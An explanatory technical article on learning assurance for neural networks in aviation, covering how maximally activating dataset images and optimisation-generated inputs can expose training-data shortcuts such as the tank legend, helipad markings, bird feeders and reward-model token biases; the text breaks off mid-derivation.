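# Checking training data and learned behaviour with maximally activating and generated inputs

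## What learning assurance is, and what it assumes about the training data

Learning assurance is the set of planned activities that give confidence that a function learned from data meets its requirements. The term comes from aviation, where a regulator has to approve safety-critical software before it flies. Engineers there now want to use neural networks for jobs such as spotting other aircraft in a camera image. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets from examples. Because no engineer writes down what the function should do with a given picture, confidence in the network rests largely on whether the examples resemble what the system will meet in flight and whether the network learned from them what its designers intended.

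One way to check training data and what a network has learned from it is to look at the inputs to which the trained network responds most strongly. A developer can select these inputs from existing datasets or generate them by optimisation. If an aircraft detector responds most strongly to pictures without aircraft, the data or what the network learned from it is probably flawed. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes this check for aircraft detection. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation in the EU, produced the document jointly with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software with machine learning.

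CoDANN II followed a first project, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020. That project studied learning assurance, a concept EASA had introduced in its roadmap for artificial intelligence, and produced a development process for it. CoDANN II ran from July 2020 to May 2021, and its report was released on 21 May 2021, according to Aviation Today (2021). The current public extract, version 1.1 of January 2024, includes an appendix on graphics processors. It has no regulatory force, and under its disclaimer it is not binding advice and creates no expectation about future certification. Seven of its thirteen authors worked for Daedalean, which was bringing this kind of system to market. EASA nevertheless drew on the work for its own guidance, and learning assurance remains the agency's key framework for AI-based systems, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based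 Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center.

### Why conventional assurance does not carry over

Engineers developing conventional avionics software start from requirements and refine them into a precise specification. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe gives the usual form: if a condition $\psi$ holds and the system $S$ runs, then $S$ terminates in a state where $\phi$ holds. Because $\phi$ is precise, it also defines what counts as misbehaviour. Goodloe calls such a specification actionable.

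Two checks, traceability and coverage, then tie the program to the specification. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that under DO-178C, the standard guidance for airborne software, each requirement must be traceable to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. This shows that the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing extraneous. Coverage requires that, for the most critical software, the tests invoke every entry and exit point and produce every possible outcome of each decision and of each condition within a decision. Any code that the requirements-based tests do not reach must be accounted for.

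A network that recognises things in pictures has no $\phi$. Goodloe's example is a classifier for photographs of birds, whose developers may have gigabytes of examples but cannot write the specification of a hummingbird. Traceability is lost too, because a network may have millions of parameters, different subsets of which matter for different inputs, and the training algorithm chose their values without reference to any requirement. Goodloe writes that "the data is the algorithm", and Durand and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to trace a parameter to a requirement has to map the data to the requirements, since the parameter came from the data.

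The obvious analogue of coverage for a neural network is a set of test inputs that activates every unit at least once. Goodloe finds this easy to achieve and not very meaningful, because a network's code has so little branching. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, makes the same complaint and adds that full coverage reveals neither unintended behaviour nor insufficient data. For example, if the training set contains no pictures taken at dusk, the omission will not show up as an untested line of code.

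This does not hold for every learned function. Goodloe gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Engineers know how to build such systems by conventional means, so they can write an actionable specification for a learned version and test against it. Such a specification is hard to write for perception.

### The parts of an image network

Most of the networks in CoDANN II are convolutional. A colour photograph enters such a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, so an image of 512 × 512 pixels is 786,432 numbers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it, using weights learned in training, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result, called an activation, is high where the image patch matches the pattern the filter responds to. The next layer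 does the same with these activations. Cima and colleagues illustrate an aircraft-detecting network in which an intermediate layer turns a 512 × 512 image into 32 grids of 128 × 128 activations. Early layers tend to respond to corners, colours and patterns, and the last layers sometimes respond to complete objects.

A classifier outputs one number per class, the class score, which developers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1 and read as a probability. A detector also reports where objects are. It outputs bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the supposed objects, and gives each box a confidence, the network's score that an object, or an object of a given class, is present there. The term is slightly misleading, because confidence is another output of the learned function and can be high when the box contains nothing of interest.

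### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw the conventional development cycle as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing going up the right. EASA and Daedalean put a second V in the middle for data and training, which gives a W.

1. *Requirements management.* Engineers set the requirements of the system and allocate some of them to the learned component, much as in any aircraft project.
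2. *Data management.* They collect, label and process data according to those requirements, and make up the training, validation and test sets.
3. *Learning process management.* Before training, they choose the performance metrics, the candidate architectures and the strategy for selecting a model, and they set up the software and hardware.
4. *Model training.* The algorithm fits parameters to the training set. Developers compare the candidates on the validation set and repeat until they have a best model.
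5. *Learning process verification.* They run that one model on the test set, which played no part in step 4, to estimate how it will perform on new inputs and to collect failure cases for the safety assessment. Trying several models on the test set can invalidate the estimate unless the developers control it carefully.
6. *Model implementation.* They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machine used for development.
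7. *Inference model verification and integration.* They check execution time and memory use, and whether the accuracy survived the conversion.
8. *Independent data and learning verification.* They go back over the data, as described below.
9. *Requirements verification.* They test the system against the requirements of step 1, again by established methods.

Other schemes exist, but Durand and colleagues see the field converging on the same three things to verify: the dataset, the trained model and the model as it runs in the aircraft.

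Step 8, which the first CoDANN report called "data verification", matters most for what follows. It is meant to close the data management cycle by confirming that the developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data meet the requirements, above all that they are complete and representative. Steps 5 and 7 measure the network against the datasets. If the datasets are wrong, good results in both steps can mean little, so somebody has to examine the datasets themselves.

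### The sampling assumption

The operational space, written $\mathcal{X}$, is the collection of all inputs the system will meet in use, together with their probabilities. For a traffic detector these are the images its camera could take within the approved operating conditions, each weighted by how likely it is. Cima and colleagues state the assumption behind learning assurance in two halves:

$$D_{\text{train}},\ D_{\text{val}},\ D_{\text{test}} \sim \mathcal{X}^{|D|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{t_1}, x_{t_2}, x_{t_3}, \ldots \sim \mathcal{X}$$

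The first half of the assumption is that each dataset $D$ consists of $|D|$ independent draws from $\mathcal{X}$. The second is that the inputs $x_{t_i}$ that arrive during operation are independent draws from the same $\mathcal{X}$. CoDANN II uses "uniform" to describe sampling that follows the probabilities of the space, so if haze is present for five per cent of flying time, it should appear in about five per cent of each dataset. The assumption is an idealisation, since consecutive frames from one flight are far from independent.

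A textbook result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows what the assumption buys. Take a network that was fixed before anyone drew the test set. Let $e$ be its error rate over the whole operational space and $\hat{e}$ its error rate on $n$ test images. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$e \le \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This bound is the simplest kind of generalisation guarantee, a statement about inputs nobody has tested. Everything on its right-hand side comes from the test set, and the formula would be the same if the test images came from some other space $\mathcal{X}'$. The bound would still be true, but it would bound the error in $\mathcal{X}'$. The guarantee therefore depends on the developers having identified the right operational space and sampled it correctly. CoDANN II calls this dependence the data–learning assurance link. More elaborate guarantees also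 need a premise about where the data came from.

This is hard to check because nobody has a list of all the images in $\mathcal{X}$. Developers work instead from the operational design domain, which consists of parameters such as altitude or time of day. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the abstract description of the input space for which the component is designed. According to the German Aerospace Center paper, EASA makes these concepts central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on defining them. The paper tries to fill this gap with a tabular language.

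Such parameters allow a straightforward test. Let $\pi$ be the function that takes an image to its parameter values. If $D$ is a fair sample of $\mathcal{X}$, then $\pi(D)$ is a fair sample of $\pi(\mathcal{X})$, so a wrong distribution of parameter values shows that the dataset is wrong. The converse fails, because a dataset can have exactly the right mix of altitudes and hours and still be wrong in some respect that $\pi$ leaves out. Cima and colleagues concede that the choice of parameters is open to human bias and that the method can handle only a fairly small number of them. They also discuss a "distribution discriminator", a more powerful check that depends less on human choices but is harder to interpret.

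### The tank detector

The standard illustration of a broken link is a probably legendary story about tanks. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version, US Army researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a network on half of each set, and it classifies the remaining 100 photographs correctly. The Pentagon then finds that it does no better than chance. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. jefftk's *Detecting Tanks* quotes an older version in which the weather is reversed. In Blay Whitby's version, the photographer took the pictures of the tanks in the morning and those of the empty range in the afternoon. Gwern found no primary source and takes the contradictions between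 versions as a sign that the story is folklore, which probably grew out of a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

As a thought experiment it works regardless. Take Whitby's cause and Yudkowsky's numbers, and set the photographs beside what a detector that must work at any hour would need, if tanks are as likely in the morning as in the afternoon:

| | Tank (story) | No tank (story) | Tank (needed) | No tank (needed) |
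|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Afternoon | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Half of the photographs in the story show a tank, and half were taken in the morning. Checking time of day and tank presence separately would reveal no problem, but two of the four combinations never occur. Cima and colleagues require the data to be uniformly distributed over {time of day} × {presence of tank}, a condition that this dataset violates before any training starts.

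If we split the 200 photographs at random into a training set and a test set of 100 each, both sets have the same two empty cells. A network that answers "tank" whenever the shadows fall as they do in the morning makes no errors on either set. The direction of the shadows is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. With $n = 100$, $\hat{e} = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error rate below about 12 per cent. In use, with all four combinations equally common, the network is wrong half the time, which is the chance performance the Pentagon complains of in the story. A test set of a million photographs with the same two empty cells would give a much tighter bound, but only on the error rate for the two combinations that appear in the data.

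Gwern thinks that dataset bias is real and that the tank story exaggerates it. Some of the other common examples are also weaker than they sound. CoDANN II describes a classifier that "turned out" to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, but Gwern points out that its makers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. A more modest and more convincing case comes from Daedalean's own work, in which an aircraft detector reported a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a roughly triangular part that resembles a cone. That resemblance may explain the error, though CoDANN II describes no experiment to confirm it.

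### Using the trained network to examine the data

The table reveals the problem with the tank dataset only because somebody thought of time of day. In Marvin Minsky's version of the story, the problem was that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, which made one set of prints slightly darker. Few engineers would list film processing as an operating parameter. But training strengthens whatever predicts the label, whether or not anyone has listed it, so a shortcut that nobody has named may well have left traces in the finished network.

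In section 4.8.1 of CoDANN II, Cima and colleagues suggest applying methods developed to explain neural networks to the trained model, in order to recognise a wrongly identified operational space. This would happen during the independent data and learning verification, or earlier. They claim little for these methods as explanations, because they think the data, the W-shaped process and the statistical argument already explain the system as a whole. Instead, they propose using pictures of what activates the network to test a premise already in use, which they compare to testing a statistical hypothesis.

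Durand and colleagues treat the network as a black box as a matter of policy. They argue that certification evaluates the performance of the whole system, so inspecting the inner layers may help with debugging but is unnecessary for the certification argument. Goodloe likewise doubts that explanations aimed at developers do much for assurance. The black-box position seems right when the test set represents the operational domain. Durand and colleagues require checks of that, using the listed parameters and the distribution discriminator from the first CoDANN report. Those checks offer less protection against a fault like Minsky's film, which lies outside the listed parameters, and inspecting the trained network is an additional way to look for such a fault.

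CoDANN II describes two ways to find inputs that make a network respond strongly. A developer can run the existing datasets through the network and keep the images that produce the highest value of some chosen quantity, such as a class score or an activation. The developer can also start from random noise and adjust the pixels until that quantity is high. Cima and colleagues expect less from the first method, because ordinary training and testing should already have turned up any errors it finds. They hope the second will reveal artefacts that nobody was looking for, such as a brand logo that the network uses to recognise helicopters.

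## Finding the images in the dataset that activate a network most

The dataset search that Cima and colleagues describe fits in one line. For a collection of images $D$ and a target quantity $g$, the number that the developer has chosen to look at, it returns

$$T_k(D, g) = \text{the } k \text{ images } x \text{ in } D \text{ with the largest } g(x)$$

The images in $T_k$ are the maximally activating inputs for $g$. If $g$ is a classifier's helicopter score, they are the images that the network classifies as helicopters with the most confidence. The search takes one pass through the network per image, about as much compute as measuring accuracy. It returns only real photographs, whereas an optimiser can produce images unlike any real photograph.

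Computing $g$ requires no labels, so $D$ need not be one of the project's own datasets. Searching the training set shows which of its examples the network responds to most, while searching unlabelled flight recordings or a public image collection can also turn up things that nobody thought to include in the training set.

### Cropping, averaging and looking below the top

A class score is one number per image, but a filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations. To rank the images, the developer has to reduce each grid to one number, usually its largest value or its mean. Ranking by the largest value picks out images with one very good match, while ranking by the mean favours images with textures that repeat across them.

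The developer also knows where in the image the largest value occurred and can crop to the region that affects the unit. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the first layer applies filters 11 pixels wide at steps of 4 pixels. The network then pools the results over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods at steps of two, and the next layer applies filters 5 positions wide. A unit in that layer takes input from a square of 11 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels a side, about 5 per cent of a 224 × 224 image. Without the crop, a viewer may think the unit responded to a helicopter in the middle of the picture when it responded to a patch of tarmac in the corner. Cropping helps less in deeper layers, where units take input from most of the image, and not at all for the class score. In these cases developers use heatmaps, which estimate how much each region contributed but have their own reliability problems.

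A single AlexNet layer has up to 384 filters, so searching once per filter can produce 384 lists of images to inspect. One way to reduce that number is to average over a group of activations and search once per group. Cima and colleagues do this for an aircraft detector, showing nine images for each of several groups in an intermediate layer. However, the average hides differences within a group. If half the units respond to rotors and half to treetops, the list will mix the two or show whichever half produces larger activations.

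Forty images are also a very small fraction of 100,000. To see whether a pattern at the top continues further down, the developer can sort all the images by $g$, divide them into five equal bands and look at a few from each. A feature that raises $g$ should become more common from the lowest band to the highest. If a feature is frequent in the top forty but about equally common everywhere else, it may come from a few near-identical pictures.

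For a detector, it is also useful to inspect the images without aircraft whose confidence came closest to the detection threshold without crossing it (near misses), and the images with aircraft that received the lowest confidence. The second group shows what the detector is likely to overlook. Cima and colleagues point out that overlooking an aircraft may be worse than a false alarm, since it can lead to a collision, yet many explanation methods concentrate on detections.

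### Thirty helipads in forty images

Suppose a developer looks at the 40 images with the highest helicopter score and sees a helipad marking, the large H painted on a landing pad, in 30 of them. This is remarkable only if the marking is rare elsewhere, so the developer checks the rest of the helicopter images and finds that 8 per cent of the whole class show it. On average, 40 randomly chosen helicopter images would include 40 × 0.08 = 3.2 with the marking. The marking is therefore about nine times as common in the top 40 as in the whole class, a ratio biologists would call its enrichment.

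If each of the 40 images independently had an 8 per cent probability of showing a marking, the probability of 30 or more showing one would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, the images may not be independent. Thirty consecutive frames of one landing are closer to one observation than to 30, so the developer should remove near-duplicates before counting.

The count suggests that images with markings tend to get higher helicopter scores, but it does not prove that the network relies on the markings. Suppose there are 1,000 helicopter images, of which 100 are close-ups of parked helicopters. A marking appears in 75 of the close-ups and in 5 of the other 900 images, so 8 per cent of all the images show one. Suppose also that the network does not use markings and gives its highest scores to helicopters that fill the frame. The top 40 images would then all be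 close-ups, and we would expect 75 per cent of them, or 30, to show a marking, which is the same as the original count.

The developer can test this explanation by comparing the top 40 with other close-ups instead of with all helicopter images, and the excess then disappears. But this test requires someone to have already thought of close-ups, and the developer was inspecting the network to find faults that nobody had thought of.

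Enrichment can also miss a shortcut that the network uses. A feature present in a fraction $p$ of the images can be at most $1/p$ times as common among the highest-scoring ones, so a feature in 90 per cent of the images can hardly stand out. In the tank story, morning light appears in all of the tank images and therefore in all of the highest-scoring ones, so its enrichment relative to the tank images is one. Its enrichment relative to the whole dataset, where half the pictures are from the morning, is two, but a network that had learned to recognise tanks would give the same ratio.

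Testing whether the network relies on the marking requires images that show the marking without the helicopter, or the helicopter without the marking, because reliance is about how the network would respond in those cases.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected such images for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to find "harmful" shortcuts. These are features that are enough on their own to make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent.

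Their target quantity takes some explaining, because it avoids part of the problem with the helipads. The network they examined, a ResNet50, computes 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer. It multiplies each by a weight for class $k$ and adds up the products to get the class score before scaling. Neuhaus and colleagues took these 2,048 products for every training image of the class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most. The score then splits exactly into one contribution per direction:

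$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Here $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ adds to the score of class $k$ for image $x$. Sorting the training images by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ instead of by the whole score finds the images for which component $l$ adds the most. For the class "hummingbird", sorting by one component found pictures of bird feeders. Feeders are visible in 15 per cent of the hummingbird training images, and another 15 per cent show part of one.

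For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variance and generated an image for each by optimisation, starting from a plain grey picture. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class most confidently. For each of the ten, a labeller saw the generated image, the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, and heatmaps for all six. The labeller marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the class object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The labeller marked 337 components, of which 322, across 233 classes, remained after a second labeller checked them.

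So the 322 shortcuts were found using generated images as well as dataset images. Neuhaus and colleagues think the training images are in principle enough to identify a shortcut, and that the generated image mainly helps to judge how harmful the shortcut is. But they did not measure how many of the 322 a labeller would have found without the generated image.

The researchers then tested for the shortcuts in real photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, another public dataset, by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and looked for pictures that contained the suspected shortcut but not the object. The ResNet50, which was trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, classified pictures of feeders and red flowers as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". Three ordinary classifiers made the same mistakes. In some of the pictures a bee sits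 on the feeder, and the networks still predicted "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

These pictures show that the mistake happens, but not how often. The researchers kept a picture only if all four classifiers got it wrong, so the classifiers agree because of how the pictures were selected. To compare classifiers, they built a larger set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 shortcuts. They included a picture if two labellers agreed that it showed the shortcut without the object and at least two of the four classifiers predicted the object's class. The spurious score is the probability that a random test image of the class gets a higher class score than a random picture of the shortcut alone, averaged over the 100 classes. A network that ignored the shortcuts should score 1.

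| Network | Trained on | Test accuracy | Spurious score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |

The selection rule still biases the set against the four classifiers that helped to choose it. This bias does not seem to explain much, since ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, scores 0.802 and the larger ConvNeXt-L, which was not used in the selection, scores 0.803. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with separate classes for "bird feeder" and "eucalyptus", reduces the problem but does not remove it. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem comes mainly from the training set, because networks with quite different designs share it. That seems right to me,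 but all of these networks were trained on ImageNet or a dataset built around it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of how people labelled them.

The last column of the table shows results after SpuFix, a correction that deletes the positive contribution of the components marked as spurious. The robust ResNet50 improves a great deal but loses 0.6 points of accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute part of this loss to test images where the class object is barely visible and the network had been right because of the shortcut. The correction also provides evidence that the network relies on these components, since removing them changes its predictions in the expected direction. The gains are much smaller for the better networks, to which the researchers had to transfer the components from the ResNet50.

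An earlier study by Singla and Feizi searched the same classes using the five most important single units for each, and did not find the bird feeder. When Neuhaus and colleagues compared the two approaches on Singla and Feizi's network, the top five units for "hummingbird" all gave similar images, while the top five components gave different kinds. The choice of $g$ to sort by therefore strongly affects what a developer finds in a dataset.

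*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method that needs no labeller. It takes the internal feature with the most influence on a class score, then measures how often each other feature is active together with that one and how much the network relies on each. A feature counts as a shortcut if the network relies on it but it rarely accompanies the class. Other features often accompany the class without the network relying on them, as with the helipad in the close-up example. The published examples of shortcuts come from the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image network. The definition assumes that the rate of co-occurrence comes from an unbiased environment. If only biased data are available, a shortcut that always accompanies the object will look like a legitimate cause.

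### One unit with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the assumption made so far, that a unit responds to whatever its top images share, can fail badly. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a unit and looked for the sentences that made it largest.

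In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated unit 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Any one of these lists alone would have supported a confident description of the unit, but the three descriptions would have been quite different.

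The researchers then measured how common this was, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single units and 14 per cent of the random sets, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. However, both also found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets ranked by a random weighted combination of the 768 numbers. On average, a single unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

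The result for random combinations is the most damaging, because there is no reason to think BERT learned to use a combination that the experimenters drew at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain it by the geometry of the model. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so changing the collection changes the pattern. The annotators also add some error, since one found a pattern in about 56 per cent of the sets while another reported 1.6 patterns per set.

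A few outliers also dominated the rankings. One oddly punctuated question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 units, and the most unusual 1 per cent of the Quora questions filled 48 per cent of all the top places. Leaving these out did not remove the illusion. In an image dataset, an overexposed frame might similarly top the lists for dozens of units without revealing anything about those units.

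Looking at the whole range of activations was more informative. The researchers split each ranking into fifths and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next, which would happen by chance for 1.7 per cent of word-unit pairs. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9 per cent showed one in all four collections, but this is still far more than would be expected by chance. Some units therefore do have a stable meaning, but the top ten sentences from one collection are a poor way to find it.

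It is unclear how much of this applies to aircraft detection, because the experiments were on text and Bolukbasi and colleagues leave images to later work. The problem is also less severe when $g$ is a class score, because the label defines what the score should mean and the developer only has to notice departures from it. An intermediate activation has no such label, so the developer should at least repeat the search on a second dataset from a different source, and mix random sets of images with the top sets without telling the viewer which are which.

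### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A search through a dataset can miss a fault because the input that would reveal it may not be in the dataset. This problem doesn't arise in one special case. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to reward models, which are networks that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number for how much people would prefer that response. It learns to do this from examples in which people chose between two responses. This number is the obvious choice of $g$.

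Language models build text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words, symbols and fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues used ten publicly available reward models to score possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model. Because the search covered every token, it found each model's highest-scoring one-token answer to this question.

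Two models from the same developer gave very different lists. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" first and had slurs and terms for violence and sexual assault at the bottom. The one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first and had mostly code fragments at the bottom, but "homosexuals" was second from last, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. If words for minority groups appear mostly in responses that people rejected as offensive, a model can learn to give the words themselves low scores.

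To check the models against people, the researchers used a website where 12,515 visitors had compared more than 7,000 things, people and concepts two at a time. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical order, averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between pairs of models. People ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the average rank across the models was 6,591st. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

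Even an exhaustive search does not settle what $g$ measures. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead, many tokens that had scored badly as the greatest thing scored badly again. A code fragment, for example, is a poor answer to either question. The first list alone therefore cannot show whether the model treats a low-scoring token as bad or only as an unsuitable reply. The models also tended to give common words higher scores, which human preferences would not obviously produce.

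Christian and colleagues could not confirm their explanation, because the developers of these models had documented their training data poorly. They also saw signs that a model's preferences came partly from the language model it was built on, though the evidence was statistically weak once they accounted for the model's benchmark ranking. A follow-up from the same group, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), combined the token search with reward models that the researchers trained themselves under controlled conditions, and its title states the conclusion. When someone uses the method to audit a dataset, a strange result at the top or bottom of the list may therefore come from data that somebody else used at an earlier stage, rather than from the dataset being audited.

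Scoring every possible input is practical only when inputs are very short. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already gives 16 billion two-token answers, and Christian and colleagues had to use optimisation to generate longer candidates. A camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, each with 256 possible values, so nobody will ever score more than a tiny fraction of the possible images.

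### Would ordinary testing have found the same faults?

Cima and colleagues object that testing should already have caught such errors. This is true of wrong answers on labelled images. If the top of the helicopter list contains a traffic cone labelled "no aircraft", the test report already counts it as a false alarm. The ranking can still help to explain the error. Cima and colleagues suggest retrieving the dataset images that put the network in a similar state to the one behind a false alarm, to tell a systematic error from a one-off. They think this could have helped with their own detector's false alarms on cones.

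Testing exposes one false association that networks learn from ImageNet. Water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the networks associate jets with fireboats and label many fountains with jets as fireboats. The test set includes fountains, so these errors appear in the results for that class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar outcome with a planted shortcut. The researchers put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep but left the test images unchanged. The network learned to rely on the square and labelled many of the test sheep as cows. Testing revealed the errors but not their cause, and a heatmap didn't help because it highlighted the sheep. The researchers found the cause by identifying the training images that had most influenced the prediction, which showed sheep with red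 squares.

But the test worked only because the test images had no squares. If the researchers had added the squares before randomly splitting the data, the network would have looked excellent, as the tank detector did.

An average can hide errors even when they are in the test results. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* (2026) notes that networks can reach high average accuracy while relying on shortcuts. Its method groups images by where in the picture the shortcut lies. Across five datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, the groups had different error rates. Ordinary testing could in principle have found all these errors, but only if the tester already knew how to divide up the images.

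The objection fails altogether for correct answers. All 40 images in the helipad example show helicopters, and the network classifies them correctly, so a test report records 40 successes. The network would go wrong on an empty helipad. If one image in a thousand in operation showed an empty helipad, a test set of 5,000 drawn at random from those images would contain about five, and the probability of its containing none would be under 1 per cent. But if the photographers only took pictures of helipads with a helicopter on them, the test set would contain none, however large it was. Neuhaus and colleagues likewise say that monitoring test performance cannot reveal the fault in their examples of feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus.

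Cima and colleagues are right if the test set is a fair sample of the operational space, but that is the assumption they want to check. A search restricted to the same images has a related weakness. If none of them shows an empty helipad, the search can return 30 helipads with helicopters but never an empty one. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided this by sorting nine million pictures from outside ImageNet. An aircraft developer could do the same with unlabelled footage from ordinary flights, ranking the frames by the network's helicopter confidence and looking at those near the top that contain no helicopter.

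## Generating images that maximise a network's response

A developer who has no photograph of an empty helipad can instead compute an image from the network itself. Cima and colleagues write the task as

$$x_0 = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x \in X}\,\bigl(g(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

$X$ is the set of all images of the right size. It is far larger than the operational space $\mathcal{X}$, and most of these images look like television static. The target quantity $g$ is the same as in a dataset search. $R$ is the regulariser, a penalty that should be low for images resembling photographs and high for other images. The solution $x_0$ is a generated input.

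Researchers call this method activation maximisation or feature visualisation. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it in 2009, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). They applied it to networks trained without labels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman say that, as far as they know, they were the first to use it on networks that classify ImageNet photographs.

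### From noise to a picture

Activation maximisation adjusts the image while holding the network's parameters fixed, the reverse of training. The usual procedure, which the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) also describes, is as follows.

1. Choose the target quantity $g$ and keep the parameters as training left them.
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and compute $g$.
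4. Work backwards through the network from $g$ to the pixels. This gives the gradient $\partial g/\partial x$, which contains one number for each number in the image, namely the rate at which $g$ changes as that number rises.
5. Move the whole image a small step along the gradient, and then correct it slightly so that it stays smooth or otherwise natural.
6. Repeat from step 3 until $g$ stops rising or a set number of steps is over.

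Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write step 5 as

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is the correction, for example a slight blur. This is a little more general than subtracting a penalty $R$, because some useful corrections are not the gradient of any penalty.

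Generating one image takes much more computation than scoring one photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 steps per image. Each step includes a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Generating one of their images therefore takes about as much computation as running 7,700 photographs through the network.

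For a classifier, the developer also has to decide whether $g$ is the class score before or after scaling to a probability. Cima and colleagues give the scaled score as their example, but Simonyan and colleagues recommend the unscaled one, which gave clearer images when they tried both. The optimiser can raise a scaled score by lowering the scores of other classes. Suppose a network chooses between "helicopter" and "aeroplane", and an image has an unscaled score of 5 for each. The scaled helicopter score is then 0.5. If the optimiser lowers the aeroplane score to 0, the scaled helicopter score rises to 0.993, although the image looks no more like a helicopter than before. Olah and colleagues also got clearer images from the unscaled score, but they are less sure that this is the reason, since the scaling may simply make optimisation harder.

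### Three networks and a logo

A linear example can be solved by hand. Suppose an image consists of three numbers, which give the strength of a rotor, a brand logo and blue sky, and the helicopter score is a weighted sum $g(x) = w \cdot x$. Take $R(x) = \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, which penalises large values. The gradient of $g - R$ is then $w - 2\lambda x$, and setting it to zero gives

$$x_0 = \frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

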